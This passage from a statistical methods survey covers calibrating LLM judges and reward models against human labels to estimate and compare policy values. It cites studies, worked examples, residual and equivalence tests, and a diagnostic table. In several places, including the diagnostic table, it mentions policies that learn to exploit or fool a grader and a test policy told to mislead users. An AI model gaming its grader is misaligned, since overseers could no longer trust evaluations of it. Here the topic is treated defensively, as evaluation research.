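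*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem in LLM judges that check deployed transaction agents. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so the Rogan-Gladen correction had nothing to correct. The paper concludes that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true defect rate without independent human data, which is slightly too strong. If people had established that the judge catches one in five defects of the relevant kind, and it flagged none in 1,000 random conversation turns, the defect rate would probably be below about 1.5 per cent. For a newly learned trick, however, nobody knows what share the judge catches, and it may be zero.

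### Reward models that overrate particular policies

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (*CHARM*, 2026) looked for policies that reward models score too highly. They used five reward models to score many policies' responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a public test set. They then compared each policy's average score with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which summarises how often users preferred that policy's responses.

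Average scores mostly rose with Elo ratings, but some policies were overrated, especially Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra training on preferences. Reward models sometimes scored it above models with much higher Elo ratings. Zhu and colleagues observe that the overrated policies had all gone through preference optimisation, as one would expect if such training teaches policies to produce answers that graders score highly. They didn't compare each policy with the same model before that training, so the pattern doesn't establish the cause.

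To measure the problem, they compared two win rates for a policy $O$ against a reference policy $R$. One comes from the reward model, as the average of $\sigma(s_O - s_R)$ over prompts. The other comes from the Elo ratings:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

The mismatch measure is the absolute difference between the predicted and Elo-based win rates, divided by the larger of $P$ and $1-P$. With GPT-4o-mini as the reference, the SimPO model's mismatch was 0.16 under one reward model and between 0.51 and 0.64 under the other four. Because the divisor is at least one half, the predicted win rates differed from the Elo-based ones by at least 0.08 for the best reward model and 0.32 for the worst.

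Those numbers come from a bad case, because Zhu and colleagues chose the pair of policies with the largest mismatch. The comparison with people is also indirect, because Arena users judged other responses to their own prompts, and nobody labelled the AlpacaEval responses that the reward models scored. Some of the difference could come from the prompts, or from reward models that exaggerate score differences.

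Their remedy first adds a constant to all of the overrated policy's scores so that the two win rates match. It then relabels pairs of responses using the adjusted scores and trains the reward model further on those pairs. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which had the largest mismatch, this raised accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, from 68.7 to 73.9 per cent. The reward model with the smallest mismatch gained almost nothing on the chat part and lost 0.3 points on the benchmark as a whole. The first step matters most for calibration, because if a policy needs its own constant to bring its scores into line with human preferences, a single map from score to outcome cannot be right for both that policy and the others.

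### A reward that stayed calibrated during training

Optimisation doesn't always ruin calibration. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using a 26-billion-parameter judge for the reward. Without seeing the reference answer, the judge estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then fitted a Platt curve on 1,024 labelled solutions written by four other models. They kept the curve fixed throughout training.

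Over 100 training steps, the policy produced 25,600 solutions, and an answer key showed which were correct. The judge's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and the share of correct answers, was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but took its probabilities directly from next-token predictions, had an error of 0.141 in its own training run. The average reward from the first judge stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the reward should have risen relative to accuracy.

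The policy's accuracy on a held-out test also rose, from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for a policy trained on the answer key. Both policies' solutions grew from an average of 837 tokens to about 1,050, so an increase in length during training does not prove exploitation.

A direct estimate based on these rewards would have been about 5 percentage points too low, an error as large as the entire gain from training. But the error hardly changed during training, so comparisons between stages would have been accurate to within about 2 points.

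The calibration was less accurate on hard problems. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight attempts. The average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. They attribute this to fitting the curve on solutions to problems of mixed difficulty. Of the labelled solutions, 36 per cent were correct, so the curve's probabilities were too low for a policy that usually succeeded and too high on problems where the policy usually failed.

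Applying the curve fitted on mathematics to four other subjects reduced the first judge's calibration error on all four but increased the second judge's on all four. Whether a map transfers therefore depends on the judge as well as on the responses. On programming tasks, 74 per cent of the solutions the first judge scored above 0.9 were correct. A judge that doesn't run the code can miss a failure on an unusual input.

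The study is encouraging but narrow. Its labels come from an answer key, so it did not test whether a map to human acceptance would stay accurate as the policy is trained. A wrong final answer is also harder to disguise than an unhelpful essay. The main result comes from one run of 100 steps, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge.

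### Moving a map between tasks

In the largest test of whether maps transfer, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted maps on a source task and applied them to a different target task. The eight tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, summaries and programming, with 40 questions each. Two small language models answered the questions, and 13 judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. Most judges had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gave 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model, source task and target task.

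The labels came from automatic checks, such as matching a number or running unit tests, rather than from people. Summaries and one set of factual questions had a cruder check based on word overlap, with a small language model deciding borderline cases. Each transfer kept the same answering model, so the study doesn't directly test a change of policy.

#### Why unlabelled responses are not enough

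Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a target task using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data, unless it makes assumptions about the target outcomes. Their proof uses a target task with only one possible input and score. People would find 25 per cent of the answers correct in one world and 75 per cent in another. The unlabelled data are the same in both worlds, so any method must give the same prediction $q$ in both. Its error is $|q - 0.25|$ in the first world and $|q - 0.75|$ in the second, and at least one of these is 0.25 or more.

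The same argument applies to a change of policy. In the example with invented sources, an analyst could not work out the new policy's acceptance rate from its unlabelled data alone, however much they collected. To do without labels, they would have to assume something about how people would react to the responses.

One such assumption is that the full text of the prompt and response determines the probability of acceptance, whichever task or policy it came from. Afrin and Shihab show that importance weighting then recovers the target error of any map $g$:

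$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(g(S),Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\,w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)\,]$$

Here $\ell$ is a measure of prediction error, $X is everything the judge reads, and $w(X)$ is the frequency of $X$ in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data. The source must be able to produce every kind of text found in the target. For two policies on the same prompts, $w(X)$ is the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$. The assumption about people is plausible for a change of policy, but these weights were unusable for long responses.

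Afrin and Shihab created artificial shifts with known answers so they could separate failures of the theory from failures of the estimated weights. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

| Kind of shift | Platt scaling, no weights | Estimated weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores change a lot, and a Platt curve has the wrong shape | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
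| Scores change slightly | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Outcomes at each score change | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

Weighting helps when the distribution of scores shifts and the calibration curve can't fit the whole range, but it can't help when the outcomes at each score change. On the real tasks, the estimated weights had no effect. They were nearly uniform after clipping, with an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, even though the source and target questions overlapped so little that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. As with the stabilised weights in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, a high effective sample size did not show that the source data covered the target.

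#### What a difference in accuracy reveals

The gap in an answering model's accuracy between two tasks correlated only weakly with how badly a Platt map performed when transferred from one task to the other. The correlation was 0.25 with the first answering model (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 with the second. Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the map's performance would have raised the first figure to 0.44, making the relationship look much stronger.

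The gap is unreliable because it can be zero even when the map is wrong at every score. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and half 0.75, and these are the true probabilities of being correct on the source task but are reversed on the target task. Accuracy is 50 per cent on both tasks, so the gap is zero, but every prediction on the target task is wrong by 0.5. The average prediction is still correct, so mean transport holds and the direct method would give the right value.

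Afrin and Shihab prove that a map's average absolute calibration error is at least as large as its absolute mean residual. They combine this bound with the accuracy gap to build a test that rejects a map when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. In their simulations, the test made no false rejections, but it caught only 13 per cent of the bad maps with 1,024 labels on each task, and none with 256 or fewer. It is weak partly because it must allow for errors in several estimated averages at once. To estimate a policy's value, an analyst needs only the mean residual, which they can measure directly with labels from the target policy.

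#### What 16 labels can do

Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a few target labels would be better used to fit a new map. For each transfer, they counted a map as harmful if its squared error on the target task was higher than that of the judge's raw probabilities. These results cover the 448 transfers with the first answering model and the eight main judges.

| Map | Labels used to fit it | Mean squared error | Harmful transfers |
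|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | none | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from the source task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the target task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target task | 0.243 | 9% |

The difference between 34 and 9 per cent reflects changes in both the method and the source of the labels. Switching to target labels reduced the harm rate from 34 to 12 per cent for Platt scaling, but only from 13 to 9 per cent for temperature scaling. The estimates are imprecise because they come from just eight judges and eight tasks. For temperature scaling on target labels, the 95 per cent interval for the harm rate runs from 0 to 24 per cent.

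The judges' raw probabilities are very easy to improve on. Predicting 0.5 for every answer would give a squared error of 0.25, far better than their 0.414 and almost as good as the best map in the table. Temperature scaling does well largely because it can pull overconfident predictions towards 0.5. This is little use for value estimation, because a map that predicts close to 0.5 for every answer will put every policy's value near 0.5. Platt scaling with target labels is better for this purpose because its average prediction matches the mean of the labels it is fitted to, although the mean of 16 labels can easily be wrong by 0.1 or more.

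Maps fitted on another task helped less with better judges. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters outside the main group, a Platt map from another task increased the squared error by 0.018 on average and was harmful in 55 per cent of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, such a map increased the error by 0.052, while a Platt map fitted on 16 target labels reduced it by 0.052 and was never harmful. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result rests on a single judge and 56 transfers.

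### When the acceptance rate changes

A new policy may be better or worse than the old one. An analyst who has only the logging policy's labels can then choose between two assumptions. A calibration map assumes that people accept the same share of responses at each score under both policies. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge passes the same share of acceptable responses and fails the same share of unacceptable ones. This second assumption holds under label shift, where the outcome rate changes but the distribution of scores within each outcome group doesn't. Unless the judge is perfect, the two assumptions can't both hold when the acceptance rate changes.

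The choice can matter a great deal. In the 200-label example, the judge that passes ratings of 4 and 5 passed half of the logging policy's responses. People accepted 68 per cent of those it passed and 24 per cent of those it failed, for a value of 0.46. Suppose the judge passes 60 per cent of a new policy's responses. The calibration map gives

$$0.60 \times 0.68 + 0.40 \times 0.24 = 0.504$$

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 0.686. From the same pass rate, the estimated gain is 0.04 under the first method and 0.23 under the second. The ratio of the first gain to the second is the squared correlation between verdicts and human outcomes, here about 0.2, so the two assumptions give very different estimates when the judge is weak.

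The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed, so it is right under pure label shift, where only the share of acceptable responses changes. Lee and colleagues simulated this case for a policy with a value of 0.5, varying the share of accepted responses in the labelled sample from 0.25 to 0.75. Their correction stayed unbiased. Prediction-powered inference and a map from verdicts to outcomes did not, because with fixed error rates they need the labelled sample and the new policy to have the same acceptance rate. For a judge that passes 90 per cent of acceptable responses and fails 70 per cent of bad ones, the map would estimate the value of 0.5 as 0.32 if people had accepted 25 per cent of the labelled responses, and as 0.66 if they had accepted 75 per cent.

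Real changes seldom involve label shift alone. Afrin and Shihab tried a different label-shift correction, which estimates the new outcome rate from unlabelled scores. It cut the squared error from 0.233 to 0.214 under their artificial label shift, but on the real tasks it made predictions worse than the raw probabilities in 49 per cent of transfers.

The right assumption depends on how the new policy differs from the old one. If developers select among the logging policy's responses by score, the calibration map's assumption is the natural one within the labelled range of scores. If the new policy makes the same kinds of mistakes as the old one but less often, stable error rates are more plausible. Neither assumption suits a policy that has learned a new style or a way to exploit the judge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can change a judge's error rates and suggest estimating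 the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

When the error rates do change, the Rogan-Gladen correction magnifies the mistake. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the rates measured on the logging policy, $q_1'$ and $q_0'$ the new policy's true rates, and $\theta$ its true value. With plenty of data, the error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\theta\,(q_1'-q_1) - (1-\theta)(q_0'-q_0)}{J}$$

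If the judge in the example passes an extra 10 per cent of the new policy's bad responses and $\theta$ is 0.5, the estimate is too high by $0.05/0.44$, or 0.11. A policy that exploits the judge causes this kind of error because its bad responses pass more often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much judges' error rates vary between policies. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, and two larger models judged the answers. The table gives $J$ for each policy and Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, as estimated by three methods.

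| Subject and judge | $J$, Gemma 3 | $J$, Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | PPI++, labels for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
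| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |

In biology, both judges were much better at assessing Qwen 2.5's answers than Gemma 3's, and they were especially poor at identifying Gemma 3's wrong answers. Using shared error rates for the two policies gave the wrong winner by a wide margin, with 95 per cent intervals that excluded zero. The corrected estimates were further from the truth than the raw verdicts in all four rows. In mathematics, the difference between the two policies' values of $J$ could be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead even though the policies were practically equal.

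PPI++ used separate labels for each policy, so it needed neither assumption. It showed no clear difference between the policies in mathematics and correctly identified the better one in biology, but its biology estimates were about 0.09 to 0.10 too high. With judges this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, and the two biology estimates may share the error of one unrepresentative set of labelled answers.

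## Testing the map on the target policy

An analyst can test whether acceptance rates or a judge's error rates carry over to the target policy with human labels on a random sample of that policy's own responses, called a check sample. The direct method's error is the mean residual under the target policy, and the mean residual in the check sample estimates it.

### Drawing the sample and computing the residual

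1. Fix the map, the judge and the judge's prompt. Decide how many responses to label, how large an error would be acceptable and which groups of responses to examine.
2. Draw responses at random from the target policy's scored responses.
3. Have people label them under the same rubric as the original labels, without seeing the score or which policy wrote the response.
4. Subtract the predicted outcome from each human outcome, average the differences and compute an interval.

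The map has to be checked on labels that weren't used to fit it, because fitting pushes the average residual on its own labels towards zero. The check sample also has to be random, as the original one does. When Landesberg and Narayan used a calibration sample with 30 per cent positive outcomes, compared with 51 per cent in the test data, the calibrated estimates were 0.14 too low. A check sample with the same kind of skew would give a wrong residual.

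If some prompts have several responses in the sample, their residuals are probably similar, and the standard error should allow for this. With $\varepsilon_i$ for each residual, $\bar\varepsilon$ for their average and $g$ for a prompt,

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in g}(\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)\Bigr)^2}$$

With one response per prompt, this standard error is nearly the same as the usual standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. With two responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.4 between their residuals, it is about 18 per cent larger than that.

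In the running example, the isotonic map fitted on the logging policy's 200 labels estimates the new policy's value at 0.574. This time, suppose the check sample of 100 responses has exactly the same mix of ratings as all 5,000, and people accept 50 of them.

| Rating | Responses | Accepted | Acceptances the map predicts | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.075 |
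| 3 | 15 | 3 | 4.1 | −0.075 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 18 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 32 | −0.05 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 57.4 | −0.074 |

The standard error of the mean residual is 0.044, so its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.160 to 0.012. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't reject the map (p = 0.09).

This standard error treats the map as fixed, which is right for testing whether this particular map gives the right value. Landesberg and Narayan recommend adding the uncertainty from fitting the map, which is right for testing whether people's acceptance rates at each rating really differ between the two policies. Here that would raise the standard error to about 0.056.

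An analyst who tests several policies will sometimes reject a sound map by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent error rate by the number of tests, so with four policies each test has a 1.25 per cent error rate and each interval extends 2.5 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This reduces false alarms but makes a bad map more likely to pass.

### Errors that cancel in the average

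The mean residual can be zero even when the map makes large errors. In the earlier response-length example, the map underrates short responses by 0.20 and overrates long ones by the same amount. If half of the target policy's responses are long, these errors cancel and the mean residual is zero, but the estimate becomes wrong if the mix of lengths changes.

The analyst should therefore also average the residuals within score bands, lengths and prompt types. Landesberg and Narayan suggest ten score bands. With 100 accept-or-reject labels, each band would contain about ten labels, and its mean residual would have a standard error of about 0.14. Two or three broad groups are therefore more realistic. If an unplanned comparison reveals a possible problem in one group, new labels from that group can show whether the problem is real.

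A test detects some kinds of error better than others, so a pass is evidence only about the kind it is designed to detect. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) simulated audits of confidence scores. When an error of 0.05 depended only on features other than the score, a test that used those features detected it in 13 per cent of runs with 100 labelled prompts, 44 per cent with 500 and 98 per cent with 2,000. When the error depended only on the score, a test based on the score alone detected it in 68 per cent of runs with 500 prompts, compared with 56 per cent for the feature test.

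### Which policies passed

Landesberg and Narayan ran the mean-residual test on the four target policies in their benchmark, using GPT-5's ratings as the outcome and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. The map transferred well to three of the policies, and all three passed. The fourth, which was told to mislead users, failed with a mean residual of −0.31 (p < 0.001).

They argue that this policy's rank is still valid because its corrected value of about 0.48 is well below the others' 0.75. But 0.48 must be the estimate before correction, which puts the corrected value near 0.17. If 0.48 were the corrected value, the uncorrected one would be 0.79, and the map would have ranked the misleading policy first. The map would then have ordered at most six of the ten pairs correctly, but the calibrated direct method averaged more than nine. Their conclusion about the rank still holds, since the correction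 only lowers the value of a policy that was already last.

In Landesberg and Narayan's programming experiment, unit tests supplied the outcomes, and GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the policies. The mean residual on its own programs was −0.065 (p = 0.006). They attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's bias towards its own output and advise against letting a model judge itself without a check.

A weak judge would explain the result equally well. GPT-4o-mini's programs passed the tests 80.9 per cent of the time, and the logging policy's passed 87.4 per cent of the time. This 6.5-point difference equals the residual, so the map must have predicted about 87.4 per cent for both policies. Judge scores that contained no information would have led to the same prediction. For a policy that wrote deliberately faulty code, the pass rate was 56.0 per cent and the mean residual was −0.280, so the map's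 prediction fell by only about 3 points when the pass rate fell by 31. A constant prediction of 87 per cent would also have passed the check on the other two policies, because both had pass rates near that figure. Grading GPT-4o-mini's programs with a different model would help to separate self-preference from general weakness.

### How large an error can pass

Landesberg and Narayan take the three passes to mean that the map is unbiased for those policies. A test that finds no error may simply have had too few labels. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias $b$ at the 5 per cent level, the analyst needs

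$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{b^2} = \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

labels, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, as it might be for outcomes on a fine rating scale, detecting a bias of 0.05 takes about 125 labels and a bias of 0.02 takes 784. Accept-or-reject outcomes are noisier. In the running example $\sigma$ is about 0.44, and a bias of 0.05 then takes about 600 labels. With the Bonferroni correction for four policies, it takes about 860 for each policy.

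| Labels per policy | Smallest bias with an 80% chance of detection, $\sigma = 0.2$ | The same, $\sigma = 0.44$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.123 |
| 200 | 0.040 | 0.087 |
| 600 | 0.023 | 0.050 |

Landesberg and Narayan advise 50 to 200 labels per policy. That is more than enough to detect failures like the one in their benchmark, since detecting a bias of 0.31 takes only about 16 labels, even with accept-or-reject outcomes. It is too few to reliably detect the smaller errors that matter when policies are close. If $\sigma$ is 0.44, a bias of 0.05 would pass the test 87 per cent of the time with 50 labels and 64 per cent of the time with 200. In the running example, if the map's true bias equalled the observed −0.074, a check sample of 100 would miss it about 60 per cent of the time.

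Fiedler's mathematics comparison, described earlier, is an example of such a miss. The interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, but using shared error rates still made one of two practically equal policies appear clearly better. Fiedler calls an interval that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration between policies.

### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the analyst must show that the error is small. The analyst chooses a margin $m$, the largest mean residual that would not change the decision, and runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that the mean residual is $-m$ or lower in the first test, and $m$ or higher in the second. Rejecting both at the 5 per cent level is equivalent to finding that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

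*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applied this method to human ratings of 250 pairs of responses on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. Ordinary tests found no significant difference from 3 on any of eight measures but, as the paper notes, this alone doesn't establish equality. All eight measures passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.30 points, chosen in advance.

A small sample can make passing impossible. For accept-or-reject outcomes with $\sigma$ at 0.44 and a margin of 0.05, the 90 per cent interval extends beyond the margins until the sample has about 210 labels, even if the observed residual is exactly zero. The usually recommended 50 to 200 labels therefore can't certify a map to within 5 percentage points. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 660 labels if the true mean residual is zero and about 1,330 if it is 0.02.

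*AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether an LLM can label as well as human annotators, has the same problem. Its equivalence version passed LLMs truly equal to the annotators in only 7 per cent of simulations with 100 items, 36 per cent with 200 and 52 per cent with 300.

The margin should be based on the decision. If a developer requires a value of 0.50 and the map estimates 0.58, an overestimate of less than 0.08 wouldn't change the decision. When two policies are ranked, their errors can have opposite signs, so a margin of 0.05 on each allows an error of up to 0.10 in the difference.

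In the running example, the 90 per cent interval for the mean residual is −0.146 to −0.002, so the test is inconclusive at a margin of 0.05. The map doesn't pass, because the interval extends below −0.05. But we can't conclude that the error exceeds the margin either, because the interval also includes values between −0.05 and −0.002.

### Withholding, correcting or refitting

When a policy fails the residual test, Landesberg and Narayan withhold its estimated value by default. They report the size and direction of the bias, then either refit the map with labels from that policy or use those labels alone. Rankings among the policies that pass can still be valid. They also withhold values when more than 5 per cent of a policy's scores fall outside the labelled range and the map is flat at the ends. In that case, they report only rankings and bounds.

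The residual test and the score-range check are separate protections, and the paper is inconsistent about which one triggers the withholding rule. The text says a failed residual test does, but the pseudocode checks only the score range. The current version of the paper's software, *CJE*, also ties the rule to the score range and makes the residual test, which can return "inconclusive", optional. In the earlier example, the policy that invented sources had the same scores as the logging policy, so a range check would not have caught it.

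The simplest alternative to withholding is to add the mean residual to the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan prefer a refit because this correction fixes only the average. But only the average matters for estimating a policy's value, and the correction works for any map shape if the human labels are a random sample. Withholding makes more sense when nobody has labelled the target policy's responses, when the labels come from a different population of prompts, or when the analyst wants predictions for individual responses or subgroups.

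In the running example, the corrected value is $0.574 - 0.074 = 0.50$, with a 95% interval of ±0.086. The 100 labels alone also give 0.50, because the sample has the same mix of ratings as the full set, but their interval is ±0.098. Using the ratings narrows the interval by removing the uncertainty about whether the sample contains too many good or bad ratings.

The analyst should report this corrected value even though the test didn't reject the map. Correcting only after a rejection would leave any errors that the test is too weak to detect. The correction raises the standard error from about 0.034 to 0.044, but the uncorrected estimate has a smaller typical error only if the difference between the policies' acceptance rates at the same ratings biases it by less than about 0.03.

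The correction changes the comparison with the logging policy even more. The map predicted a gain of 0.114 with a standard error of 0.015. After the correction, the gain is 0.04, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.15, so the data no longer show that the new policy is better. For target policies without labels, *CJE* reports how much calibration error would reduce the estimated difference to zero. Here that is 0.114, and the check sample can't rule out an overestimate of that size.

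A small correction sample can reverse a conclusion. In Arawjo's synthetic example of interview feedback, 15 blind labels per version were enough to correct the judge's length bias and show that the concise version was better.

Refitting is worth the extra labels when the residuals vary with the score or when the analyst will reuse the map. The analyst shouldn't simply pool the old and new labels. In the running example, a map fitted on all 300 labels gives the new policy a value of 0.548, because two thirds of the labels are for the logging policy's responses. Fitting only on the new policy's labels gives 0.50, but the lower end of that map is very uncertain because only five responses were rated 1 and ten were rated 2.

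### When the judge is worth using

With labels on the target policy's own responses, the judge only adds precision. In the running example, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 130 labels without a judge. At the earlier prices of half a cent per score and one dollar per label, 5,000 scores cost \$25 and save about 30 labels. The first 1,000 scores cost \$5 and save about 26 of those labels.

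A worse judge saves fewer labels but does little harm if the analyst lets the data determine its weight. Fiedler shows that the best weight in PPI++ is approximately

$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J}{p(1-p)}$$

for a pass-or-fail judge, where $\theta$ is the policy's value and $p$ the judge's pass rate. As $J$ approaches zero, so does the weight, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the labels. At that point the analyst might as well drop the judge.

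Using one map for many policies saves more labels, but testing the map also requires labels. The 660 labels that could certify a map to within 0.05 could instead estimate the policy's value to within about 0.04 without any judge. Certifying the map for a single policy therefore takes as many labels as measuring that policy directly. It is worthwhile only if the developer can reuse the result, for example on later samples of similar prompts or on minor variants of the same model, and each reuse assumes that any changes don't affect the map's accuracy. When there are only a few policies, *CJE*'s documentation recommends labelling a random slice of each, with at least 20 labels per policy.

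The same documentation reports a test with human outcomes, using 29,511 records from HealthBench Consensus in which physicians judged whether medical responses met stated criteria. Two judges were overconfident by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration with 5 per cent of the labels, or nearly 1,500, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the full result. A plain average of those labels would have a standard error of about 1.3 points or less if the records were independent. In this single run, calibration removed a large bias, but the results don't show that using the judge improved on the labels alone, and the run didn't test a map on a new policy.

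### Diagnosing problems and reporting results

| Symptom | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals have the same sign at every score | The judge overrates or underrates this policy's responses in general | Add the mean residual and report the corrected value |
| Residuals change sign as the score rises | The map has the wrong shape for this policy | Refit on the policy's own labels and test again |
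| The mean is near zero, but lengths or prompt types differ | Errors cancel, often because the map lacks an input | Add length or the prompt's reference score |
| More than 5% of scores fall outside the labelled range | The map is extrapolating | Label those responses, and report bounds until then |
| Recent residuals are larger than older ones | The judge, the prompts or the policy has changed | Fix the judge's version, and refit on recent labels |
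| Scores jump after training on the grader, and residuals turn negative | The policy exploits the grader | Rely on human labels, and try a different grader |
| The interval extends beyond the margin on either side | Too few labels | Collect more, or report the corrected value with its interval |

Fiedler's checklist for reports asks for the quantity being estimated, the correction method, whether policies share a calibration sample, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. For pass-or-fail judges, it adds $q_0$, $q_1$ and $J$ for each policy with intervals, and the difference in $J$ between policies. A report on a calibrated value should also state:

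- who or what supplied the outcomes, and the exact question they answered
- which policies' responses have labels, how many, and how the analyst selected them
- the mean residual on the target policy with its interval, or a plain statement that nobody checked it
- the margin, if the report claims that the map transfers, and whether the analyst set it in advance
- the share of scores outside the labelled range, and any prompts dropped from the analysis

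For the running example, we would report the new policy's value as 0.50 (95 per cent interval 0.41 to 0.59), based on 100 human verdicts on its own responses and 5,000 judge ratings. We would also report that the map from the logging policy overestimated this value by 0.074 (interval −0.012 to 0.160), and that the check was too small to establish whether the map's error on the new policy is at most 0.05.
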